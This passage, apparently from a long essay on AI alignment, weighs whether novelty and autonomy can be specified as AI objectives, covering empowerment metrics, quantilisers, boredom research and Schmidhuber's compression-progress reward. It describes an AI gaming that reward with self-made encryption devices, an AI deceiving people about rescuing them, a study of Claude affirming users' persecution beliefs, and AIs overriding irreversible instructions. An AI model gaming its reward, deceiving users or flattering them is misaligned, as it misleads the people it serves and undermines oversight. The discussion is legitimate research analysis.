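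Yudkowsky no longer relies much on the example of boredom. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that the book says little about the old fragility thesis because current techniques are too poor to produce an AI with every human value except one. He expects an AI's goals to differ from ours much more widely than that.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the only safe design is an AI with no values of its own. It would defer entirely to its operators and not mind if they modified it or shut it down. Harms fears that any other preferences, even good ones, would become distorted as the AI improved itself. His design avoids the need to specify variety or satisfaction, but it makes the operators' values very important. Carlsmith suggests that an AI might instead act as a conscientious objector, refusing to take part in something abhorrent but not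 resisting if people then retrain it.

### Why autonomy is hard to score

People may also want to stay in charge for its own sake. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky writes, "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do." He compares this to wanting a love affair with another person rather than with a puppet that seems to be one.

This makes autonomy awkward to add to an objective. Suppose the woman whose life an AI manages would have picked the same job, city and friends herself. A score based only on these would be the same whether she or the AI chose them. To tell the two lives apart, the objective has to score how they came about. A utility function can do this if each outcome O is a whole history, but somebody then has to say which histories count as her choosing for herself.

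Counting a person's decisions won't work as a measure of her autonomy, because an AI could raise the count by making her choose every light bulb in her building. A better test is whether her life would have gone differently if she had chosen differently. But suppose the AI offers her two jobs and will respect either answer. It knows that she takes the job it describes first 95 percent of the time, and it decides which to describe first. Her choice makes a difference, but the AI has almost settled where she will work. It can't avoid this by staying neutral, since it has to describe one of the jobs first. It could toss a coin to pick the order, but it would need to do something similar for every detail that might sway her.

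A commenter on *free to optimize* objects that Yudkowsky's preference makes a person's utility depend on the detailed thinking of the AI that is trying to help her. It does, but people already care about the thinking behind what others do for them. A man who discovers that his friends have been letting him win at chess for years may well feel cheated, even though the discovery doesn't change any of the moves they played.

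If people expect an AI to rescue them whenever things go badly, they may take less care, and their choices will matter less. The AI could pretend that it wouldn't help and then help anyway. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence might succeed at this deception, but people who want to steer their own lives don't want the AI to fool them. To keep people careful, he would rather change their environment than change them. For example, he considers a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough for people to plan their own futures.

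In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a superintelligence that sets up such a world, fades into the background and eventually vanishes when nobody needs it any more. He adds that he could not program this picture into an AI directly, because it is only what his merely human mind comes up with.

Yudkowsky also says that people are known to be happier when they steer their own lives. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, in which autonomy is one of people's basic psychological needs and you act autonomously when you endorse what you are doing. You can therefore take advice, or even orders, and still be autonomous. Researchers usually measure autonomy by asking people how free they feel.

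That evidence gives a hedonist a good reason to protect people's sense of autonomy. It is much weaker evidence that real control matters beyond the feeling of it, because in ordinary life people who feel in charge of their lives usually have a fair amount of control over them. A superintelligence might be able to provide the feeling without the control, and a questionnaire about how free people feel would not detect the difference.

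### Maximising what people are able to do

If designers can't say what people want, they might have an AI protect people's ability to get whatever they turn out to want. Researchers call this ability empowerment. An early definition, from 2005, measured how much information a person's actions can transmit to the later state of the world. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define it in terms of goals instead. A person's power in a situation s is

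W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)²

where g is a goal she might have, the sum covers all such goals, and V(s, g) is the probability that she would reach g if she had that goal. V takes account of her habits, her limited knowledge and how other people behave. If she can be sure of getting any one of eight different evenings, her power is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

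The objective does not include novelty, but it still gives a low score to Yudkowsky's endless replay, because a person who can do nothing to change the next day has hardly any power, however blissful that day is. An AI with this objective would also not need to force variety on anyone, since a woman who could do something else each evening keeps her power even if she always watches the same series.

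A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), explains how this differs from an assistance game. The proposed AI forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants, so it does not have to decide whether the series is a preference or a bad habit. It still needs a model of how people would behave if they had each possible goal, which is one of the things Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

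They also combine the power of different people in a way that protects those who have little. In a simple version, the total is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−W)

with one term for each person. If two people have 2 bits each, P is 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, P falls to 0.68, although they still have 4 bits between them. Once somebody has dropped from 2 bits to 1, no finite increase in the other person's power can bring P back to 1. An AI therefore could not justify taking most of one person's options by making another almost omnipotent.

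This objective can go wrong for a man who has walked the same hills for forty years. Suppose he has eight possible ways to spend the day, and half the time he goes for his walk out of habit, whatever his goal is. If his goal is to walk, he is certain to reach it, but he would reach each of the other seven goals with probability 0.5. His power is log₂(1 + 7 × 0.25), or about 1.5 bits. If the AI cured him of the habit, his power would rise to 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham want their AI to have a reason to improve people's thinking, which would often be welcome, but an AI with no beliefs about what people want cannot take into account that he loves his walk.

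Commitments cause a similar difficulty. A woman who takes monastic vows or has a child gives up many other things she could have done, perhaps gladly, and the formula may record this as a large loss. The size of the loss also depends on which goals the designers include. If they list eight colours of paint and two careers as separate goals, losing a career counts for no more than losing a colour.

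Heitzig and Potham are cautious about their proposal. In 2025 they judged that it might be safer than objectives based directly on utility. The 2026 paper adopts the working hypothesis that an AI can be both safe and useful without knowing anyone's actual goals, and leaves the empirical tests to a companion paper.

### Limiting how hard an AI optimises

An AI might do less damage with a flawed objective if it did not always choose the action with the highest score. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 design, the probability of choosing action a is proportional to

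(−Q(a))^(−β)

Here Q(a) is the action's expected long-term score, which is always negative, and scores closer to zero are better. β controls how strongly the AI favours better scores. Suppose two actions have scores of −1 and −2. The AI picks the better one two thirds of the time if β is 1 and 97 percent of the time if β is 5. As β grows further, the AI behaves more and more like an ordinary maximiser.

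Choosing this way makes the AI less extreme but doesn't help it notice that its objective is wrong. If a flawed plan scores −0.5 and a sound one scores −1, the AI with β at 5 is 32 times as likely to pick the flawed plan. Many mediocre options can also make the AI unlikely to pick a good one. With one action at −1 and a thousand at −2, the same AI picks the best action only about 3 percent of the time.

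A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, stays closer to ordinary behaviour. It starts from a trusted source of actions, such as what human assistants do, and picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q. If q is 1 percent, the quantiliser is at most 100 times as likely as a human assistant to take any particular action. If human assistants would take a ruinous action once in a million decisions, the quantiliser would take it at most once in ten thousand.

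This may work well for boredom, because hardly any human assistant would plan a thousand identical evenings. But the guarantee covers only one decision at a time, and a one-in-ten-thousand risk adds up quickly if the AI makes many decisions a day. A quantiliser also can't do anything that the trusted source would never do.

### Norms for helpers, and a society that can change course

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should aim to meet standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. A good doctor, for example, tells her patients what she knows, asks for their consent and keeps their secrets. She leaves them to decide how to live instead of trying to maximise how well their preferences are satisfied.

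Norms of this kind can protect autonomy without defining a good life. An AI assistant might be free to book the concert tickets a woman asks for, but not to choose her friends without asking her. But many existing norms developed around helpers with limited power. We let a shop assistant recommend a coat because he can't predict, to within a few percent, how likely each possible remark is to make us buy it. People would have to work out new norms for an AI that could make such predictions.

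MacAskill applies a similar idea to society. He uses the word "viatopia" for a society that may be far from ideal but is well placed to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Its members would need to avoid catastrophe, keep many options open and be able to learn from each other's arguments, but they would not yet need to know how much novelty the best lives contain.

This is an appealing aim for people who disagree about whether repeated bliss is wonderful or worthless, because they don't have to settle the question now. But it doesn't guarantee a good result. If near-best futures are as rare as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, a free and thoughtful society could still fail to reach one.

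### When people choose badly or give up control

An AI that follows instructions will sometimes follow bad ones. Suppose a woman asks it to make all her decisions for the rest of her life. Refusing would override her choice, but if the AI agrees, she may never make another important decision. It could agree on the condition that she can take back control at any time. But the AI would influence almost everything that might lead her to do so, and after ten contented years the idea might no longer occur to her.

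Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that people were giving up control. They found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rate was substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude agreed with people who believed that others were persecuting them, or told them who was morally in the wrong. In others, it wrote complete personal messages that users then seem to have sent word for word.

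Fewer than 1,500 of these conversations, or one in a thousand, were severe cases. That is reassuring about a typical chat, but the same rate across a hundred million conversations could mean nearly 100,000 severe cases. The word "potential" matters because a conversation rarely reveals what the person did next. A man who asks for help with a difficult letter to his brother may have already decided what to tell him and only need help with the wording.

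Two other findings cast more doubt on the idea that people will keep steering if AI systems let them. Disempowerment potential became more common over time, and users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more of it. People may give up some control because they like the result, and a company that trains its models to earn approval could unintentionally encourage this. The ratings are short-term judgments, though, and some of these users might change their minds after relying on Claude's judgment about their marriage for a month.

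The case for letting people steer depends partly on their being able to correct their bad choices afterwards. A superintelligence could remove that ability. If its operators told it to fill the galaxy with copies of one blissful experience, and it obeyed, there might be nobody left to reverse the decision. An AI could refuse irreversible instructions, or require much wider agreement before acting on them. Its designers would then need to say which irreversible choices it should leave to individuals, since having a child is also irreversible and few people would want an AI to forbid it.

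## Whether boredom is a value or a way of searching

If every capable agent got bored, designers wouldn't have to specify novelty as a value, because a superintelligence would seek variety for practical reasons. Tim Tyler argued for something like this in a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, an essay in which Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities that matter most to the value of the future.

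### The case for boredom in every capable agent

Tyler thinks boredom is mainly a tendency not to sample the same spot repeatedly, and that any agent needs it to search a large space efficiently. For example, someone looking for a good restaurant in a strange city should not eat at the first one every night. On this view, boredom is a universal instrumental value, meaning it is useful for almost any goal. He thinks human boredom is at least partly like this, since how fast people tire of something depends on the activity, and they mostly don't tire of food or sex.

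Yudkowsky accepts that any agent may have to divide its effort between exploring (trying options that might turn out better) and exploiting (using the best option it knows). But he thinks the emotion of boredom is only one way of exploring, and not the most efficient. His example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Early on, it puts a lot of resources into research because it can use any better method it finds for a very long time. As the research turns up less and less, it moves those resources into production and repeats the best method it has found.

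Tyler correctly replies that this AI stops exploring only because it has run out of things to find, and that an AI in the middle of a large search would still behave as if it were bored. The important questions for the future are how long a superintelligence's search would last and whether it would bring any variety into people's lives.

### When exploring stops paying

Take a woman who plays one game a day. The game she knows is worth 8 a day to her. Any untried game is worth 10 a day with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and she needs one day to find out which. If she has T days left and sticks with what she knows, she gets 8T. If she tries one new game and then plays whichever is better, she can expect

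0.1 × 10T + 0.9 × 8(T − 1) = 8.2T − 7.2

The trial therefore gains her 0.2T − 7.2, which is positive only if she has more than 36 days left. With 100 days left she gains 12.8, and with 10 she loses 5.2.

If the new game is a dud, she can try another the next day, and the same threshold applies. Starting from 100 days, she has time for 64 trials before they stop being worthwhile, and the chance that all of them fail is about one in 850. On average she needs ten trials to find a game rated 10. Once she finds one, she stops exploring for good, because no untried game can beat it.

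An AI that expects to run for a million days has a much stronger reason to try the next game than she does, because it has longer to benefit from finding a better one. But it will also need about ten trials on average, and it will spend nearly all the remaining 999,990 days on one game. The share of time spent exploring therefore shrinks as the future gets longer. This is the best argument for Yudkowsky's side, and it seems right for any world with a fixed set of options, one of which is best.

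Tyler's view would be stronger if there were always something better to find. If for every game there were another worth 10% more, a player with enough time might never settle on one. An AI that maximises pleasure from a fixed supply of energy would probably run out of improvements eventually, but for other goals the search might last far longer, and nobody knows how long.

Even an endless search need not make anyone's life varied. The woman has to spend a day on a game to learn about it, but a superintelligence could often learn the same thing by calculation. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, again and again, while AIs without consciousness do the tedious work of looking for a better one. Those AIs explore as much as Tyler could ask, but nobody in the civilisation has a new experience until they find a better level.

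### What a changing world adds

The example assumes that a good game stays good. Suppose instead that a game worth 10 lasts D days on average before it becomes worthless, that new games keep appearing, and that the game worth 8 is always available. If the woman searches whenever she has no 10, she has nine bad days on average and then D good ones. Her long-run average score is 10D/(9 + D), which is more than 8 only when D is more than 36.

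| Average life of a good game | Best long-run average score | Days spent trying a new game |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 8.0 | none |
| 40 days | 8.2 | 20 percent |
| 100 days | 9.2 | 9 percent |
| 1,000 days | 9.9 | 1 percent |

So a changing world can keep an agent exploring forever, as Tyler's argument requires. But how much it explores depends on how fast things change, which is unrelated to how much variety people want. If good finds lose their value too quickly, the agent does best to stay with the game worth 8 and never look at another.

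A superintelligence might also be able to control how fast the world changes. In the example, replacing a worn-out game takes about nine days that yield nothing, so an AI would have good reason to stop its best game from wearing out. Rivals could keep the world changing despite the AI's efforts. The AI would then keep exploring, but perhaps mostly to find better ways to deal with the rivals.

Yudkowsky and Tyler largely agree that people evolved to get bored because exploring was useful, though Yudkowsky thinks people now want novelty for its own sake. A designer might also give a young AI a drive to explore, then let the drive fade once the AI had learned better ways to decide what to investigate. If Yudkowsky is right, people would still want variety after the drive faded, but the AI would have stopped providing it.

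### What bored people are missing

Psychologists mostly study felt boredom, and their definitions emphasize repetition less than one might expect. The definition by Eastwood and colleagues doesn't mention it. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) builds on a model by Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson in which people get bored either because a task does nothing for their goals or because it demands too much or too little of their attention. In one experiment the paper cites, distracting noise made a comprehension task more boring. In another, people found a task less boring when their performance earned money for charity, though the task was just as repetitive.

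Agrawal and colleagues propose that boredom signals the value of exploring. In their model, what an agent can expect from an action is

Q + VOI

where Q is the reward it expects on current knowledge and VOI is the value of information, meaning how much the action will improve later choices. They approximate VOI as gain times need. Gain is how much better each later choice will be, and need is how many such choices there will be, with later ones counting for less. In the woman's game, with no discount for later days, the gain is 0.2 a day, the need is T − 1 days, and trying a new game costs her 7 today, because it pays 1 on average instead of 8.

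The model explains why a job gets more boring the longer you do it. Agrawal and colleagues imagine one option that always gives a reward of 1, and another whose reward starts at 0 and is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 at each step. An agent that keeps choosing the steady option doesn't see the other one change. After four steps, there is a 5 in 16 chance that the other option's reward is above 1. After a hundred steps, the chance is about 46 percent, and the reward may be far above 1. The unseen option's expected reward is still 0, but checking it has become more valuable, because the agent can switch if the reward is above 1 and otherwise go back after one bad turn.

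Geana and colleagues tested the link between boredom and information in three experiments in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (2016). According to Agrawal and colleagues, participants in the first experiment predicted a series of numbers between 0 and 100. For some, the numbers clustered around an average they could learn. For others, every number was equally likely, so there was nothing to learn. A third group saw each answer before giving it, so they also had little to learn. People rated themselves more bored when they were learning less.

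When participants could move between the three versions, they spent the most time on the one with a pattern to learn, although the trivial version paid best. In the third experiment, people played a gambling game while they waited for another task. Those who expected a more interesting task found the game more boring, even though they could not leave it early. People who were more bored also explored more within the game.

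This is good evidence for Tyler's view that felt boredom is related to searching. But the second experiment also fits Yudkowsky's account. Participants gave up money to learn a pattern in laboratory numbers that they would presumably never use again. Either they were following a rule that is usually useful elsewhere, or they liked learning. Geana and colleagues suggest that information-seeking is so basic to learning that it may have acquired its own value, independent of immediate reward.

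The signal also works badly for some people. Danckert, in *Boredom*, likewise suggests that boredom signals when an animal should switch between exploring and exploiting. But the people who are bored most often do both badly, because they have trouble choosing anything to do and then trouble concentrating on it. Agrawal and colleagues also mention that a boring task raised people's ratings of fatigue more than a demanding one did. That is hard to reconcile with a model in which boredom and fatigue signal different things, unless the ratings were poor measures of either.

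In the best-known experiment in this area, published in 2014, Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone for fifteen minutes with only their thoughts and a button that gave an electric shock. All of them had felt the shock beforehand. Among those who had said they would pay to avoid another, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed the button at least once.

Some people apparently find having nothing to do so unpleasant that they prefer a little pain. The study is much weaker evidence that people want novelty, because the participants already knew what the shock felt like. Some may have wanted to check whether the shock was as bad as they remembered, and more than half never pressed the button. One man, whom the researchers treated as an outlier, shocked himself 190 times, which suggests he was not looking for variety.

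### Hanson's contented winners

In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that most people have the preference Yudkowsky describes. He pointed to people who happily keep winning with the same approach year after year. He suggested that if they want a new car every year or a promotion every two years, it is because such novelty signals status, not because they hope to learn from it.

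If he is right, an AI could give these people status without variety. Other commenters replied that such lives only look repetitive from a distance. A salesman who uses the same pitch for thirty years still meets new customers, eats different lunches and watches his children grow up. He would probably find it unbearable to live one day of that career over and over.

On Yudkowsky's account, the salesman may have all the novelty he needs. Yudkowsky asks for novelty in activities broader than breathing and narrower than thinking, where there is still something to learn. He doesn't want people to get bored with breathing, which they have to repeat in order to do anything else, or with thinking, which is different every time. But his claim is difficult to test, because nearly every life contains some novelty of this intermediate kind, and the person living it may never have had to decide whether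 he wanted it.

People also seem to differ a great deal in how much novelty they want. One commenter contrasts players who can enjoy the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times with players who must have the new *Final Fantasy*, and thinks it would be wasteful for an AI to press ever more complex games on the first group. If the two groups had to split limited resources, the *Mario Kart* players could make their half last much longer. An objective that required the same amount of novelty in every life would serve many people badly.

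### Psychologically rich lives

In *A psychologically rich life* (2022), the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate argue that a life can be good because it is psychologically rich, which they define as having a variety of interesting experiences that change the person's perspective. They consider this distinct from happiness and meaning.

Oishi and other colleagues had already asked 3,728 people which kind of life they would choose if they could have only one. The participants lived in the United States, Japan, Korea, India, Norway, Singapore, Portugal, Germany and Angola. Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically Rich Life* gives the range of answers across the nine countries:

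| Life chosen | Lowest national share | Highest national share |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 49.7% | 69.9% |
| Meaningful | 14.2% | 38.5% |
| Psychologically rich | 6.7% (Singapore) | 16.8% (Germany) |

So Hanson is right about what most people put first. But the survey covered only their top priority, and someone who chose happiness may still want some variety for its own sake. Nor is the share who chose the rich life a minimum for how many people value variety in itself, because some may have chosen it for the excitement or for the stories they could tell afterwards. To decide how much an AI should value novelty, researchers would need to ask how much happiness people would give up for variety when they could have nearly all of both.

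More people show this preference when asked about their regrets. Researchers asked people in the United States and Korea what they regretted most, and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or richer. About 28 percent of the Americans and 35 percent of the Koreans said richer. One person regretted not going to a four-year college and felt they had missed some interesting experiences.

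Variety seems to be distinct from happiness. Young (2021), in *We've neglected the role of "psychological richness"*, describes a comparison of students who went abroad with students who stayed on campus. The two groups started with similar scores for psychological richness. The travellers' scores then rose well above the others', while their scores for happiness and meaning did not change. If the travellers valued the trip, and if the questionnaires measured all its effects on how they felt, they valued something besides feeling good.

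However, researchers give largely instrumental reasons for wanting such a life. According to Young, people who seek variety may cope better in difficult, changing environments, and the desire for variety may protect them against boredom. In the University of Florida's *Psychologists introduce third path to a ‘good life’*, Westgate says the idea came from asking why some people feel unfulfilled although their lives are happy and meaningful. An AI that could remove that feeling would resolve their complaint without adding any variety to their lives.

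In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) asked 158 students and then 435 American adults how often they had felt each of 100 emotions in the past month. People with happy lives, defined in the study as lives they were satisfied with, tended to report happiness, satisfaction and little regret. People with psychologically rich lives reported delight or thrill, and also grief.

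A hedonist could hardly count the grief as a benefit. If people with rich lives would choose them again, grief included, they may want something other than the most pleasant life available. But the study measured what people felt in one month, not whether they would choose the same life again. People with eventful lives will probably have more to grieve over, whether or not they wanted eventful lives.

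The psychologist Todd Kashdan, who studies curiosity, thinks his field has accepted the idea of psychological richness too quickly. In *Psychological Richness*, he discusses a draft critique by other researchers, which has not yet been peer reviewed. They object that the idea's supporters infer from "some people value richness" that "everyone would benefit from it". Upheaval can be good for a traveller who loves it without being good for a monk who has thought hard about his life and wants the same quiet day again. They also note that when Oishi's team asked people to describe an ideal life in their own words, people mentioned family, work, money and peace. Richness mostly came up once the team supplied a checklist that included it.

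That last objection to treating novelty as a value is weaker than it looks, because people rarely list things they have never had to do without, such as oxygen. The objection about the monk is stronger, because he may value sameness for its own sake.

The critics also reanalysed the questionnaire and found that it seems to measure four or five things instead of one. The questions about novelty formed one group and the questions about boredom another. If this holds up, it fits the distinction between novelty value and felt boredom, and a single richness score could hide which of the two a person cares about.

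### The tedium of immortality

Philosophers have approached the same question by asking whether an endless life would have to become boring. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that it would. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at age 42 for three hundred years. Everything has become joyless to her, so she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

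Williams distinguishes desires you have only on the assumption that you will be alive, such as wanting a warm bed tonight, from categorical desires, which give you a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a novel. He argues that over an endless life, a person whose character stays the same will eventually have had every experience that could mean much to her. If her character keeps changing so that new things come to matter, it is unclear why she should care now about the life of the person she will become.

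A drug that prevented boredom would not satisfy him. He observes that people can fail to be bored because they have stopped noticing or reflecting. If boredom is only a signal to look elsewhere, it serves no purpose in a life where there is nowhere else to look, and an AI might as well switch it off. But if people value novelty for itself, boredom correctly signals that they lack something they value, and switching it off hides that loss.

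John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures exhaust themselves, so a man who climbs a mountain to prove to himself that he can has no reason to prove it again. But people return to good meals, music, sex and prayer throughout their lives, and Fischer thinks they could do so forever if they spaced these pleasures out sensibly. Bostrom's cups of tea would also be repeatable pleasures.

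Fischer's argument seems right about how people would feel, but it also shows how little novelty might be enough. If someone had a thousand repeatable pleasures and enjoyed one a day, each would recur in less than three years. An AI could run that cycle forever without necessarily boring anyone. Fischer's argument gives no reason to object, as long as the pleasures stay fresh. Yudkowsky wants a steady supply of things not yet learned, so for him the cycle would be a longer version of the same repeated day.

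Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa (2009) distinguish situational boredom, which is a response to particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, a lasting lack of interest in almost everything. Elina has the habitual kind, and they argue that Williams has not shown that repeating the same experiences many times must produce it. Danckert's account of boredom-prone people supports their argument. These people have lived for ordinary lengths of time and can't have run out of things to do, so their boredom must have another cause.

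Their argument is a good answer to the claim that immortals would inevitably feel bored, but it leaves open whether an immortal who feels fine has lost something. Yudkowsky describes a related fear, which he calls unreasonable. He imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game until it can watch its own program run and sees the same steps each time. He worries slightly that anyone who fully understood intelligence would come to see every problem this way. He doesn't expect this, and one commenter points out that a musician who can analyze a Bach partita may still love playing it.

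### What would settle the question

Experiments could test whether capable agents develop a preference for variety without anyone specifying it. Researchers could train AI agents in changing worlds where exploring increases reward, then move them to a fixed world that they know completely. If the agents stopped exploring once they had nothing to gain, as the calculation predicts, then their exploring was only a way of searching. If they kept giving up reward for new experiences, and more capable agents did too, then training would have given them a preference for novelty, much as evolution may have done for people. The researchers would still have to check whether the agents preferred variety in human lives or only in their own inputs.

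To find out what people value, researchers would need a survey like Rowland's, but about repetition instead of the experience machine. Participants would choose whether a stranger lives one superb evening a thousand times or a thousand different evenings. He would be equally happy either way and never bored, the choice would affect nobody else, and nothing he learned would be of use to him. Participants could also answer that it makes no difference. The researchers would then make the varied life a little less happy, step by step, and see when people stopped choosing it.

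If most people said variety made no difference, Tyler and the hedonists would have a strong case that it matters only for what it brings. If people gave up a tenth of the stranger's happiness for variety, designers would have a rough idea of how much weight to give it. Some participants would no doubt picture the stranger getting bored despite the instructions, so the survey would have to ask what they had imagined. Even a clear result would not persuade every hedonist, since people can be wrong about what is good for a stranger. But it would be better evidence than anyone has now, because in ordinary life people who do the same things too often nearly always get bored.

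## Whether a formula can capture what is interesting

Even if surveys showed how much people value novelty for its own sake, the designers of an AI would still need a rule for telling a varied life from a repetitive one. Several people have proposed such rules, but an AI could satisfy each of them in a way that nobody wanted.

### Counting repeats

The simplest rule forbids the AI from giving anyone exactly the same experience twice. *In Praise of Boredom* shows that this rules out very little. Suppose a woman plays the same level of *Super Mario Brothers* every day. If the AI changes the colour of one pixel each time, no two days are exactly alike, but she is still playing the same level. A single pixel on an ordinary screen can show about 16.8 million colours, enough for a new version every day for almost 46,000 years.

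The designers could require experiences to differ by some minimum amount, but then they need a way to measure difference. If they compare screens pixel by pixel, inverting a video game's colours counts as a huge change, while moving a chess pawn counts as a tiny one, even though the move may decide the match. If they ignore colour, the inverted video game no longer counts as different, but neither does a black-and-white photograph of a painting from the painting itself.

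Researchers ran into this problem when they rewarded AI agents for reaching situations they had rarely seen. In a large world an agent almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to group similar ones together. What counts as rare then depends completely on the grouping, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*.

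The right grouping may also differ between minds. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who find a game fresh whenever its pixels change shade, so to us they seem to do the same thing forever. He also imagines aliens with a stricter standard than ours, who look at one day of one human life and see no reason to look at any other. Both groups could be right about every fact and still disagree with us about which differences matter, so a definition of "the same" already contains a value judgment.

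### Yudkowsky's three levels

Yudkowsky's own rule for boredom requires novelty only at the middle levels of activity. It exempts the lowest level, such as breathing, and the highest, such as thinking. What belongs at the highest level is tied up with our identity or values. He defines novelty roughly as something learnable that earlier insights did not cover. He is describing how boredom should work in the long run, and expects the emotion people have now to work differently.

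This rule deals with the coloured pixels, because a new shade teaches the player nothing. But an AI following it would need to know an activity's level, which depends on how one describes the activity. A pianist who plays the same sonata every evening is also playing the piano, making music and expressing herself. Her evenings sound repetitive if we say she is playing the same sonata, but they might be exempt, as thinking is, if we say she is expressing herself.

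A commenter on the essay points out that although driving is fairly complex, people can do it without boredom if they drive without thinking and to get somewhere. He suggests that a single exemption for things we do unconsciously as a means to something else would cover both breathing and the mechanics of thinking. This exemption is simpler and perhaps closer to how people feel, but an AI could exploit it by making more of a person's life unconscious.

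"Insight" is hard to define too. Every page of a telephone directory contains something the woman doesn't know, but she would gain little from spending a year reading it. A plumber's number and a law of physics are both learnable, so the rule needs some other way to distinguish them. An AI could also erase her memory of a discovery each night so that it was new to her every day. Designers could forbid this, but they would probably still want to let people forget films naturally and enjoy them again.

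In the earlier *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), Yudkowsky makes novelty depend on how well a mind generalises. A four-dimensional Rubik's Cube may be a wholly new problem to a person who has solved an ordinary one. A more intelligent mind might see at once that solving the ordinary cube had already solved the new one. He thinks such a mind would also have many more new problems open to it, so it need not run out. But he requires the novelty to be real to a mind that is "philosophically acceptable to us", which excludes one whose sense of repetition has been switched off. He does accept switching off boredom with one's own lowest-level mental operations, so the theory depends on judging which changes to boredom are acceptable.

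In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) tried to write the idea as a function, fun(x, y), where x is a mind and y is a piece of information. The function is true if x can turn y into knowledge and one of two further conditions holds: x has never done so before, or x considers the process fun. A new episode of a favourite series meets the first condition, looking at a familiar painting in a different mood meets the second, and washing the dishes meets neither.

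The second condition leaves room for pleasures that people enjoy repeating, such as Bostrom's cups of tea. But "considers the process fun" uses the word the function is supposed to define, and an AI could make the condition true of any activity by altering the mind. Under the first condition, reading the whole telephone directory counts as fun, although Ziesche and Yampolskiy say that many novelties bore people.

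### Rewarding progress in compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, has the best-developed formula for what is interesting. He set it out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) and other papers. His 2010 paper, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, proposes rewarding an agent for finding or creating new patterns that help it predict what it observes or compress it, which means storing it in fewer bits by using its regularities. He thinks this explains much of science, art, music and humour.

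Let h be everything the agent has observed so far, and let Cₜ(h) be the number of bits it needs to store h using what it knows at time t. This number includes the bits needed to describe the knowledge itself. In simplified form, the reward is

r(t) = Cₜ₋₁(h) − Cₜ(h)

For example, suppose the agent sees a sequence of 1,000 digits that alternates between 0 and 1. At first it stores all 1,000 bits. When it notices the pattern, it can store "01, repeated 500 times" in perhaps 40 bits, so it earns a reward of 960. After that, it earns nothing more from the sequence. It never earns anything from a record of 1,000 coin tosses, because no pattern makes the record shorter. The formula therefore makes both the completely familiar and the completely random boring, and rewards the agent for finding patterns it can still discover.

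This rule works better than the earlier ones. Recolouring a pixel gives the agent a few more bits to store but no new pattern to find. Erasing its memory doesn't help either. If it forgets the alternating pattern, it needs 1,000 bits again and loses the 960 it gained, so relearning the pattern only makes up the loss.

In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber proposed gains in compression as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. He expected such an AI to produce science and beautiful objects. In the question session, according to the article *unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead build devices that encrypt very regular data and then reveal the key.

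Suppose such a device encrypts a million 1s with a secret key of 128 bits. The result looks random, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. When the device reveals the key, the agent can store the data as "a million 1s, encrypted with this key", which might take a few hundred bits, and it earns a reward of nearly a million. The device then picks a new key and starts again. Unlike forgetting, this trick earns a reward every time, because the formula compares how well the agent compresses the same history before and after learning and so does not penalise it for receiving new data that look random.

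The agent would soon know that every message consisted of 1s, but it still couldn't compress the next one without the key. With unlimited computing power, which no real agent has, it could try every possible key instead of waiting.

A person would get tired of this game because the trick is the same each time. To build that reaction into the formula, Schmidhuber could reward only new kinds of pattern, but then he would have to define when two patterns are of the same kind. The problem with the pixels would return at a higher level. Banning encryption would not be enough, since a device could shuffle the pieces of a picture and then reveal their order.

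Schmidhuber's theory also lets designers combine the curiosity reward with an ordinary external reward in any proportion. This is sensible if they want curiosity to help an agent do something else. But the external reward would then have to represent everything else that people value, including variety in their own lives, because the compression formula rewards the AI's learning, which could continue in a world without people.

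The article suggests that Schmidhuber missed the encryption device because it was unattractive as well as odd, like the disasters people overlook when they make a wish. Experiments with an AI too weak to build such devices might not have revealed the problem either.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Researchers do use simpler curiosity rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. If the only reward is at the far end of a maze, the agent may wander for a long time without learning anything, so researchers also reward it for exploring.

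One early method has the agent predict what it will see next and rewards it for being wrong. The reward can be −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what it then saw, so more surprising observations bring a higher reward. This sends the agent down new corridors, because it can't yet predict what it will see there.

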